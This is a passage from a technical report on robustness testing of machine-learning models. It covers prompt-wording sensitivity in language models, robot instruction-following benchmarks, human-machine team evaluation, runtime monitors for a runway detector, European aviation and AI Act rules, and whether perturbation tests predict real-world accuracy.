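The mean is 85%, and the range is 78% to 90%, or 12 points. The team should report the number of wordings along with the range, because adding a wording can widen the range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen the range by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.

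A user can't learn from either figure whether rewording a particular question is likely to change the result. To find that out, the team needs the share of questions that the model gets right in all ten wordings or wrong in all ten. The ten accuracies don't determine that share. It could be as high as 88%, if the model gets the same 78% of questions right every time and the same 10% wrong every time. It could also be zero, if the errors are spread across different questions. The ten error rates add up to 150%, which is enough for every question to go wrong at least once without any going wrong every time.

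The team therefore has to keep a table with a row for each question and a column for each wording. If 700 questions are always right, 60 always wrong and 240 mixed, the result is constant for 76% of questions. To measure how often the answer itself stays the same, the team must store the answers too, because a model can give several different wrong answers across all ten wordings of a question.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, calculate a brittleness score from the same kind of table. Let $p_i$ be the share of wordings in which the model gets question $i$ right, and $\bar p$ its average over $n$ questions. The total variance of the results splits into two parts:

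$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)$$

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from results that change with the wording. The brittleness score for a set of questions is the second part divided by the total. In the example, the total is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. If the model answers 180 of the mixed questions incorrectly in four wordings and 60 in three, the second part is 0.0558 and the score is 44%.

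A language model may also give different answers to the same prompt. To separate this from the effect of wording, the team can run each question ten times with the same wording. If 200 questions still have mixed results, rewording has added little to the 240.

### Measurements on newer models

Romanou and colleagues altered six sets of multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among other models. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst change of each type, averaged over the six sets:

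| Type of change | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, split, merged or missing words | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Paraphrase | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 0.8 | 1.9 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. Picking the worst change in each group also makes the losses look larger than a typical user would see. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they could not separate the effect of the changes from chance variation between runs. They therefore treat their brittleness scores as upper limits. The scores were above 25% for the two commercial models and roughly 50% for most of the open ones.

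Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that the prompt had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools. One prompt asked only for the answer, another described an expert and a method, and a third allowed only a single letter in response. All scores were between 97.8% and 98.8%. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference.

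Scores that high make sensitivity hard to detect. GPT-5's three error rates add up to 4%, so at most 4% of the questions can have changed between right and wrong. The models may also have seen these older tests in training. Ku again found no significant effect on a 77-question test newer than their training data, but that is too few questions to rule out a modest effect.

Ku changed the instructions around clean questions, while Romanou and colleagues damaged the questions themselves. Typos in a hard question may do more harm than a change in the instructions. Reasoning may also explain part of the difference in results, but when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss under three word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

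When a model can use tools, the prompt's wording can also affect whether it uses them. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tests open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters under five wordings. In one chemistry example, Qwen3-8B called an atom-counting program under four of the wordings and answered correctly each time. When the prompt already included the program's result, the model answered correctly under all five. The wording had affected whether the model called the program, not its ability to read the result. A tester who records only the final answers would miss this cause.

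Some tests of newer models measure things other than accuracy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines which of two things a model would protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Rewording 262 prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. *AlienBench* (2026) rates the novelty of responses to one creative prompt in six wordings. Across the wordings, the average rating ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5. Some of that variation may be chance, because each reworded prompt had ten responses.

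These novelty ratings don't measure how often rewording a question makes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 answer wrongly. The accuracy figures above are for older models and may not apply to these two. A team that plans to use either one should measure how often this happens on its own questions.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and controls a robot's movements. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models in simulation. They changed the position of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 tasks. Three of the models had these success rates:

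| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% |

Some of the camera changes are large, such as moving the camera to twice its original distance or far around the scene. The rule is that the robot must still complete the task. It can't require the output to stay the same, because a robot that starts in a different pose has to move differently.

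Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm to the models, partly because the instruction had little effect on what they did. Fei and colleagues showed this by first removing the instruction altogether. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task anyway. Their tolerance of rewording therefore doesn't show that they understood language well. Similarly, a vehicle counter that always answers "five" would pass the mirror test.

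Later models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 84.6% for π0.5, a successor to π0. It also describes a design in which a planner first turns the instruction into standard steps, so a rewording never reaches the part that controls the arm. Testers then have to check the planner separately.

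*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% success with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different starting pose for its own method. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for starting poses, 87.8% overall and 98.2% on the original tasks. Its method did not solve the problems of new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects. In both cases, the developers tested their own method.

Scores from different papers aren't always comparable either. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a sample of 1,506 tasks with one attempt at each. When the camera was moved, one of its models trained with a new method succeeded on 31 tasks where the old method failed, and failed on 28 where the old method succeeded. The outcome changed on 59 tasks, for a net gain of three.

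### Who writes the rules

Writing a correct rule requires knowing how the input change affects the right answer. Mirroring a photograph doesn't change the number of trucks in it, but reverses their direction of travel and makes road signs unreadable. Changing a place name in a tweet usually doesn't change the sentiment, but "the sea was as warm as in Cuba" and "the sea was as warm as in Iceland" express different opinions. An engineer can write the general rules, but the operator should check them, because the operator knows which differences matter for the job.

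Language models now write many of the paraphrases used in these tests. Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, as did Romanou and colleagues, who point out that such paraphrases may make questions easier by putting them into standard language. Tests that use only these paraphrases could miss the difficulty of questions typed in a hurry, so a team should include real users' questions where it has them.

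The choice of prompts matters too. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five variants, including one that adds three solved examples and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Those two give the model extra help, so a higher score with them doesn't indicate brittleness in the way a lower score after changing a comma does.

Testers also have to check that each change leaves the correct answer the same. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, one language model rewrote 285 prompts and two others compared each new version with the original. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check 100 questions for each combination of question set and change. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and missing words, three experts also checked 35 each. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information, so altered meaning is unlikely to explain losses of six to nine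 points.

A tiny edit to an input can change the correct output. Swapping the first two letters of "unclear" gives "nuclear", and shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question can make an option that reads "both A and B" incorrect. Asking whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm calls for a different answer from asking about eating before 10pm. Ribeiro and colleagues gave pairs of questions like these to BERT, an older language model they had trained to recognise duplicate questions. It was right on 91.1% of ordinary test pairs, but it failed on 98.0% of the pairs that differed only in "before" and "after".

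Testers should include small changes that alter the right answer and report those results separately. If the answer should stay the same in 900 of 1,000 test pairs and change in the other 100, a model that ignores every edit passes 90% of the test but fails all 100 pairs in which the edit mattered.

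## Judging the human-machine team instead of the model alone

The tests described so far check only the model's output. In use, that output goes to other software and often to an operator, who may catch an error, overlook it or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Some testers therefore argue that a model's robustness matters only through its effect on the final decision, and argue for testing the people, the model and the surrounding software together.

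### A robust model and a robust system

The Department of Defense considers a system robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across its whole mission. By that standard, a brittle model can be part of a robust system. Suppose camera vibration makes the vehicle model miss a truck in one frame out of ten, but each truck appears in 30 frames. If the software reports every truck the model finds in at least 15 frames, the operator will almost never miss one. This works only if the misses are independent. Haze can make the model miss a truck in all 30 frames, in which case the software won't report it.

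A model can also do well on its own measure and still harm the system it is part of. The department gives the hypothetical example of a chemical attack detector whose developers have an incentive to catch as many attacks as possible. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. Such a detector could keep its detection rate under dust, damp and sensor noise because it raises the alarm for almost any input.

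The department lists brittleness and the interaction between people and machines as separate technical risks. If users can't work with a model the way their job requires, the developers have to redesign the system, even when the model performs as intended.

*A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems* (Singh, 2025) offers some evidence that a team's performance is hard to predict from its parts. Singh simulated several ways of dividing work between a human and an AI, and measured classification errors and how many improvised bombs the team hit. The combined systems' performance did not fall between the cases expected to bound it. The division of work, the environment and the interaction between the two all had statistically significant effects. Even enlarging the map while keeping the same density of bombs greatly changed how some of the arrangements compared with the others. These are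 simulations, so they can't show how often such shifts happen with real operators.

### One thousand photographs

Two equally accurate models can produce different teams. In an invented example, two models each get 900 of 1,000 photographs right, and 150 of the photographs are foggy. The fog-prone model makes most of its errors in fog. The scattered model makes errors at the same rate in all conditions, and the operator can't detect them from the photograph or the output. She identifies 80% of foggy photographs correctly, so she makes 30 errors if she takes over all 150.

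| | Model's errors in fog | Model's errors in clear weather | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog-prone model | 80 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Scattered model | 15 | 85 | 100 | 100 |

With the fog-prone model, the operator takes over in fog and follows the model otherwise, so the team makes 30 + 20 = 50 errors. With the scattered model, she has no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so she follows it throughout and the team makes all 100 errors.

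A test in fog would reverse the models' ranking, because the model with scattered errors is 90% accurate there and the fog-prone model only 47%.

The result depends on several assumptions. The operator recognises every foggy photograph, takes over only those, and is as accurate on the last one as on the first. All errors are equally costly. To vary the first assumption, let $q$ be the share of foggy photographs that she recognises, and suppose that the ones she overlooks are no easier for the model than the rest. The team's errors are then

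$$E = 20 + 30q + 80(1-q) = 100 - 50q$$

If she recognises 60% of them, the team makes 70 errors. If the developers then improve the scattered model until it makes 80 errors, the team does better with the fog-prone model only if she recognises more than 40% of the foggy cases.

The example also shows that the developers' best improvement for the model alone may not be the best one for the team. Halving the fog-prone model's errors in fog, from 80 to 40, would raise its accuracy from 90 to 94%. But the team would still make 50 errors, because the operator already handles those photographs and makes only 30 errors on them. Halving the model's errors in clear weather would raise its accuracy by just one point but would save the team ten errors. Making the model more robust in fog would help this team only if the model made fewer than 30 errors there and the operator learned that she no longer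 needed to take over.

### How a brittle model makes a poor team

To use a model well, an operator needs boundary awareness, which is knowledge of where the model stops being reliable. The Department of Defense notes that a brittle model can fail anywhere in its operating range, so its unreliable regions are hard even to describe briefly to operators.

People also find machine errors hard to anticipate or diagnose, which the department attributes to differences between human and machine cognition. An operator who can barely see a truck in fog will expect the model to have trouble too, but she won't expect it to miss a truck in bright sunshine because a few pixel values have changed.

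Without boundary awareness, she can't calibrate her trust. Suppose she follows the fog-prone model's answers 90% of the time, whatever the weather. This matches its average accuracy, but she relies on it too little in clear weather, where it is 98% accurate, and far too much in fog. The department's measures for people include two such errors, automation bias (accepting a machine's answer too readily) and algorithm aversion (rejecting it too readily).

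An operator who has stopped trusting the model may check everything herself. Checking all 1,000 photographs at 20 seconds each takes more than five and a half hours, compared with 50 minutes for the 150 foggy ones. The Department of Defense's companion volume on autonomous systems warns that if people don't understand how a system fails, they may have more monitoring work than they can handle. A tired operator may make more errors, even on photographs that the model got right.

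Each of these steps is plausible, but only experiments with human participants can show how large the effects are. Testers can also measure the steps separately, which helps them find out why a team does badly.

To measure boundary awareness, testers can show operators some photographs without the model's answers and ask whether the model will get each one right. They should report the share of the model's errors that operators foresee and the number of false warnings, because the overall score can mislead. With the fog-prone model, an operator who always predicts success is correct on 900 of the 1,000 photographs but foresees none of the model's 100 errors. An operator who predicts failure only in fog is correct on 910 and foresees 80 of the errors, with 70 false warnings.

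Testers can measure trust calibration by recording how often operators follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong, separately for each condition. A questionnaire about trust can't replace this, because people may say they distrust a model and follow it anyway. The Department of Defense says established measures exist for workload and stress.

### Measuring how the team works together

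The department already has measures for individual people and machines. For the team, it proposes to look at three things.

The first is the information each member of the team has. If the operator is looking at a map from ten minutes ago while the model analyses the current photograph, they may give different locations for a truck even though each is correct for its own source. One proposed measure, information coherency, covers how easily each member can get the information it needs and how predictable that information is.

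The department also wants to know how team members hand work to each other. If the operator and the model divide an area between them, testers have to find out who moves the dividing line, how quickly the other adjusts, and whether part of the area goes unwatched in the meantime. A machine with fixed rules may not adjust when a person changes plans.

The last is resources, such as electrical power and cooling for the machine and a manageable workload for the person. Testers rarely consider attention as a resource, so the department recommends measuring where the team directs it. Few studies have examined how the members' resources affect the team's performance.

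According to the department, counting successful missions isn't enough because tests cover too few of the possible conditions. The team may succeed for a reason that won't hold next time. For example, the operator may happen to be looking at a road and spot a truck there that the model missed. Testers therefore have to record the information the operator and the model had and the reasons for their decisions. This requires instruments inside the system, so developers have to plan for them early.

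### Runtime monitors

An operator who can't tell when a model will fail may get help from a runtime monitor, which decides during use whether to accept the model's output. The Department of Defense describes a common arrangement called runtime assurance. The machine learning model, which performs well on average, runs alongside a simpler but more dependable alternative. A decision module chooses between them for every input. It may ask:

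- Is the system in a state that was rare or absent during training?
- Is the input outside the range of the training, validation and test data?
- Is the output outside the range of earlier outputs?
- Is the output sensitive to very small changes at this particular input?

For the last question, a perturbation test becomes a check during use. The software could make ten slightly altered copies of each photograph, run the model on all of them and hand the photograph to a person if the answers differ. With the small detector from the earlier examples, this adds 0.6 seconds per photograph. Like other tests with random changes, the check misses errors that are the same on every copy, and it misses most worst-case weaknesses.

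If the system has a monitor, testers must also verify that the monitor detects unreliable outputs in time, that the system switches smoothly to the alternative and back, and that the alternative works for the cases it receives. They also need to look for harmful interactions between the parts.

If the alternative is a person, the department wants testers to check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. These problems depend on when the handovers arrive. In the example of the 1,000 photographs, the foggy ones would probably arrive together, when the aircraft flies into a fog bank. If the camera takes a photograph every five seconds, 150 foggy photographs arrive in twelve and a half minutes. At 20 seconds each, the operator can check only about 37 in that time. If the team keeps the model's answers for the rest, it makes about 88 errors instead of 50, even though the monitor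 recognised every foggy photograph.

Rare handovers can also cause trouble, because an operator who hasn't had to take over for three hours may be doing something else when the monitor alerts her. Testers should therefore measure her accuracy on the photographs that the monitor hands over, at a realistic pace and after a realistic wait. Her accuracy on an ordinary sample is likely to overstate how well she does on those photographs, since the monitor is supposed to pick out the difficult cases.

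### Monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured what monitors achieve on a task from aviation, in which a small object detector has to find the runway in images of a landing. They trained it on computer-generated images and tested it on 2,212 more, which showed 79 runways that were absent from training. They compared three monitors:

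- The operating-conditions monitor uses other sensors to check the aircraft's position and angle. It rejects the image if, for example, the aircraft is more than three nautical miles from the runway or tilts sideways by more than ten degrees.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor calculates four properties of the image, including its brightness and the amount of edges. It rejects images with more extreme values than nearly all the training images.
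- The model-behaviour monitor examines numbers from a late stage of the detector's calculation. It rejects the output if they fall outside the ranges recorded when the detector found runways correctly in training.

Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or outlined it too inaccurately. With their strict accuracy limit, the detector failed on 20.2% of the images. The table gives their results per 1,000 images. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how many errors one would expect to catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

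| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Unfamiliar input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model behaviour | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Together, the monitors catch almost half of the model's errors, but they reject 408 of every 1,000 images to do so. The model is still wrong on 105 of the 592 images they accept. That error rate of 17.7% is only slightly better than the 20.2% without any monitor. Only the model-behaviour monitor is clearly better than rejecting images at random.

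Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain (97) is close to the sum of their separate gains (127). That is weak evidence, because three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors. A better argument for the operating-conditions monitor is that it also keeps the detector from being used in conditions it wasn't designed for, even if the detector would often be correct in them.

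The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness, following Hendrycks and Dietterich. Under the mildest noise, the detector failed on 31.9% of the images. The unfamiliar-input monitor caught all the errors, but only by rejecting practically every image. In the strongest fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, although the detector was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues find such rejection rates acceptable because these conditions are rare in practice. Under a frosted blur of medium strength, the monitor caught only 60 of 386 errors per 1,000 images, fewer than random rejection would have caught. The model-behaviour monitor did poorly on most corrupted images. For example, it caught 47 of 816 errors under the strongest noise.

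A monitor can therefore be brittle too, and testers should run it through the same range of disturbances as the model. Dario and colleagues consider the monitored system's availability too low for safety-critical use. They used a small detector and three deliberately simple monitors, none of which checked whether tiny changes to the image would change the output, so better results may be possible.

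The rejection rate also determines how accurate a human fallback has to be. If a person judged all 408 rejected images, they would have to get more than 76% right for total errors to fall below 202. With the model-behaviour monitor alone, they would judge 106 images and need to get only 62% right. In a real landing, a system that rejected four images out of ten could also switch between detector and pilot many times a minute, which is unlikely to help the pilot.

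### What European rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems into levels according to how much authority they have. Level 1 systems support a person's abilities. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, a system can make decisions automatically under human oversight. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the latest version of the agency's concept paper, from June 2026, adds Level 3, advanced automation, which allows for operations where the human user is elsewhere or absent.

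The level helps determine how much evidence a developer must supply. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it classifies systems by authority and also uses their effect on safety to adjust the assurance requirements. Two identical runway detectors could therefore face different requirements if one only highlights the runway for the pilot and the other helps steer the aircraft. EASA's framework includes both technical robustness and human oversight.

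The levels also suggest which tests matter most. At Level 1, testers need to know whether pilots notice wrong suggestions. At Level 2, they also have to test whether the person overseeing the system can step in quickly enough. If nobody is present at Level 3 to make up for a brittle model, the evidence has to come from the model, its monitor and a technical fallback.

These requirements are not final. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the agency's first proposal for detailed rules, which covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA published the proposal in November 2025 and had not yet responded to the public comments by September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

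EASA wrote the proposal in response to the part of the EU AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. In that part, Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't prescribe a particular perturbation test.

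Article 15 also lets developers achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. This is close to the Department of Defense's view that a system can be robust even if the model inside it isn't. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.

Unlike EASA's levels, Article 15 doesn't vary its requirements by how much authority a system has, although what counts as appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law, which has to take these requirements into account. The Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a vehicle model built solely for an air force.

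### The case for testing the model first

People who prefer to test the model first argue that team trials come late, cost a lot and cover few conditions. The Department of Defense's companion volume supports much of this. It says that current team assessments rely on single-use test cases, which don't account for different combinations of people and machines. Extending measures of human performance to large systems is possible but takes a lot of time and resources. An autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of conditions and scenarios.

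Testing the human-machine team takes much longer than testing the model alone. The earlier haze test of a small detector, with 60,000 images, takes about an hour of computing. An operator who spent 20 seconds on each image would need 333 hours, more than eight working weeks. One operator also isn't enough, because testers can learn little about other people from 1,000 answers by the same person. If the developers retrain the model the following week, the operator's experience of where it fails may no longer apply.

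A team trial can also hide the cause of a failure. If the team misses a truck in haze, the model may have failed, the screen may have been too small, or the operator may have been tired. Testing the model alone is an easy way to find out whether it failed. A skilled operator can also make a bad model look acceptable, and the problem may appear only when someone less experienced uses it.

Singh's larger map seemed a harmless change, but it affected how the arrangements compared. Testers therefore can't infer a team's performance from its parts, nor can they assume that the results of a team trial on one map will hold on another.

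The objection about lateness is the weakest of the three. The Department of Defense says teams can often assess whether a plan for sharing the work is feasible before anyone has chosen a type of model. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that users should take part throughout development and deployment. They add that testers need to adapt traditional methods for studying human performance to systems that require monitoring after deployment.

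The objections about cost and coverage are reasons to test the model first and use the results to choose conditions for a smaller team trial. Suppose a parameter sweep finds the haze level at which the vehicle model's accuracy drops below the operator's 80%. The team trial can then focus on whether operators take over near that level. A trial with 30 photographs at each of ten nearby levels takes each operator 100 minutes. The testers should add some clear photographs on which the model is wrong, because operators who know the trial is about haze will be watching for it.

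## Do perturbation tests predict performance on real data?

A parameter sweep helps a team choose a model or plan a trial only if simulated haze predicts how the model will do in real haze. Suppose a new version of the vehicle model loses less accuracy than the old one under simulated haze and also does better on the first photographs from a snowy region. The haze test may have predicted that improvement, or the new version may be more accurate in all conditions, which the team could have seen by comparing the two versions on unaltered photographs.

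### Subtracting what clean accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate these two explanations. They first test many ordinary models on the original data and on shifted data, then fit a curve $\beta$ that gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each clean accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual and its expected shifted accuracy:

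$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose a team tests a series of ordinary vehicle models and finds that the odds of a correct answer on snow are always one third of the odds on farmland. A model that is 90% accurate on farmland has odds of 9 to 1, so the team expects 3 to 1 on snow, or 75%. It then tries three changes to that model:

| Model | Farmland | Snow | Expected on snow | Effective robustness |
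|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 75% | 75.0% | 0 |
| Larger network | 92% | 79% | 79.3% | −0.3 points |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 74% | 67.2% | +6.8 points |
| More varied photographs | 90% | 80% | 75.0% | +5.0 points |

The larger network gains four points on snow, but that is the gain expected of any ordinary model with 92% accuracy on farmland. The adversarially trained model beats its expected accuracy on snow by almost seven points, yet it still classifies fewer snow photographs correctly than the original model. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data compared with the original model. They want both this number and the margin over expected accuracy to be positive, and only the last model meets both conditions.

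### 204 models and little transfer

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The 78 models with ordinary training were the baseline. Another 86 used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or data augmentation, and others were trained on far more data. The artificial tests included 38 corruptions and several worst-case attacks. The tests on real data included photographs showing objects in varied scenes, neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people, and ImageNetV2.

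For ordinary models, clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. Among the other models, effective robustness to the corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which means it explained about 6% of the variation. The correlation for worst-case attacks was −0.05.

On one set of video frames, by contrast, adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points higher than expected, probably because neighbouring frames differ by the kind of small change that this training covers. But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models still scored 8.5 points lower on these frames than the ordinary version.

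Transfer is hard to detect on ImageNetV2, though. The dataset was meant to match the original test set, so a blur-resistant model has no additional blur to handle. Nearly all the models also lie within a point or two of the baseline, and the sampling error for 10,000 photographs is close to one point, so part of the variation that was compared with the corruption scores was noise.

Averaging over many corruptions may also hide the ones that predict performance on real data. Taori and colleagues found that brightness and Gaussian blur predicted performance on the dataset shifts better than most corruptions did. But models trained on those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on the same shifts, so a good score under blur may only have been correlated with something else that helped.

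### Where artificial robustness did carry over

An early version of these results circulated in 2019. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) with four new datasets. For one, they collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr as a real counterpart to the simulated blur in ImageNet-C. Another, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

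The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and for one trained with two kinds of data augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix. The ImageNet-R row covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With augmentation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 23.9% | 24.2% | −0.3 points |
| Simulated blur | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 51.7% | 7.0 points |
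| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 53.2% | 10.7 points |

The two models have almost the same clean error, so clean accuracy can't explain the gains in the last two rows. The training methods that Hendrycks and colleagues compared also ranked in nearly the same order on real blur as on simulated blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. That is too much uncertainty to rank the models in the middle, but not enough to explain a difference of seven points.

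However, about two thirds of the 20-point gain on simulated blur disappeared on real blur. Mintun and colleagues found that AugMix pictures resemble simulated motion blur, which may explain part of the difference.

On the other two datasets, augmentation helped very little. In one, the models were trained on Google Street View pictures of North American shopfronts taken in 2019. Testing on pictures from an older camera or an earlier year raised the ordinary model's error by less than two points, but testing on French shopfronts raised it from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered that to 55.4%, and the other three augmentations made it worse. The other dataset contains photographs of clothes with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom. No method improved performance on the changed photographs by more than its performance on unchanged ones would suggest.

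Hendrycks and colleagues refuted the claim that robustness to artificial changes never transfers to real data. But half of their new datasets showed no such benefit, so calling the results "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks" is too strong. In the later version of their study, Taori and colleagues confirm the effect on ImageNet-R, where they measure an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination of augmentations. The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Augmentation helped when texture or sharpness changed, but did little when the objects themselves looked different, as with French shops.

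### Why clean accuracy predicts so much

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to transformers. It plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on clean data, after converting both to numbers of standard deviations on the bell curve. On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.996) for ImageNetV2, 98.4% for the satellite images of FMoW and 99.0% for CIFAR-10 with simulated fog. Longer training, more data from the same source or different settings moved models along the line but not off it.

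Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory for the line. Imagine two classes as two round clouds of points, and a shift that multiplies the distance between them by $\alpha$ and the scatter within each by $\gamma$. The shift also moves the clouds in some random direction, but with thousands of dimensions this direction almost never lines up with anything a particular model relies on. Every linear classifier then loses accuracy by the same rule:

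$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 1.5$, the ratio is 0.6. A model with 90% clean accuracy falls to about 78%, and one with 95% falls to about 84%.

The theory also suggests three cases in which the rule should fail. An attacker who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts some of them far more than others. Pretraining data may reveal the direction of the shift in advance. The added noise may also have a different structure from the data. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ fell to 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that had the same correlations between pixels as real pictures. This may be because clean pictures vary little in their finest details, so two models can rely on those details to different degrees and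 still score the same until pixel noise obscures them.

For a noisy sensor, clean accuracy is a poor guide to performance on real data, and a perturbation test can add a lot. Even where clean accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data well, it may not help a team choose between its last few candidates. Miller and colleagues' models range from very poor to very good. Over such a range, $R^2$ can be close to 1 while models with equal clean accuracy still differ by a point or two on shifted data.

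### When better clean accuracy goes with worse field accuracy

Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset, tests whether a model can find tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from its training data. Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but did not remove it.

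Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the opposite relation in the same data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Among versions of a single network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals usually went with lower accuracy on the new one. The pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions retrained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

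The ordinary versions differed little in clean accuracy, and the pattern became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added a training method designed to produce unusually varied models. A typical development team would see a weaker pattern.

Higher clean accuracy can go with lower accuracy on other data when a pattern helps in one population and misleads in another. Suppose nearly every truck in the farmland photographs stands on grey asphalt. The more a model relies on asphalt to recognize trucks, the higher its accuracy on clean farmland photographs and the lower its accuracy on snowy ones, because snow hides the asphalt. A team that picks the version with the best clean accuracy will then pick one of the worst for snow.

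Wrong labels can produce the same reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images, after linking the labels to the region and corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The correlation was positive when there were no wrong labels, or when training stopped before the model had fitted them all. To fit a wrong label, a model has to memorise irrelevant details, and a shift can change those details. In a simulation with linear models, more data made the problem worse, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels.

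Few real datasets have labels that bad, so these experiments show a possible cause but not how common it is. They are still a good reason for a team to check its labels and keep versions of the model from several stages of training.

Blur and haze tests would probably not reveal that a model depends on asphalt, since the asphalt stays in the picture. The team would be more likely to catch this with a test that changes the background, such as pasting a truck onto a white field and requiring the count to rise by one.

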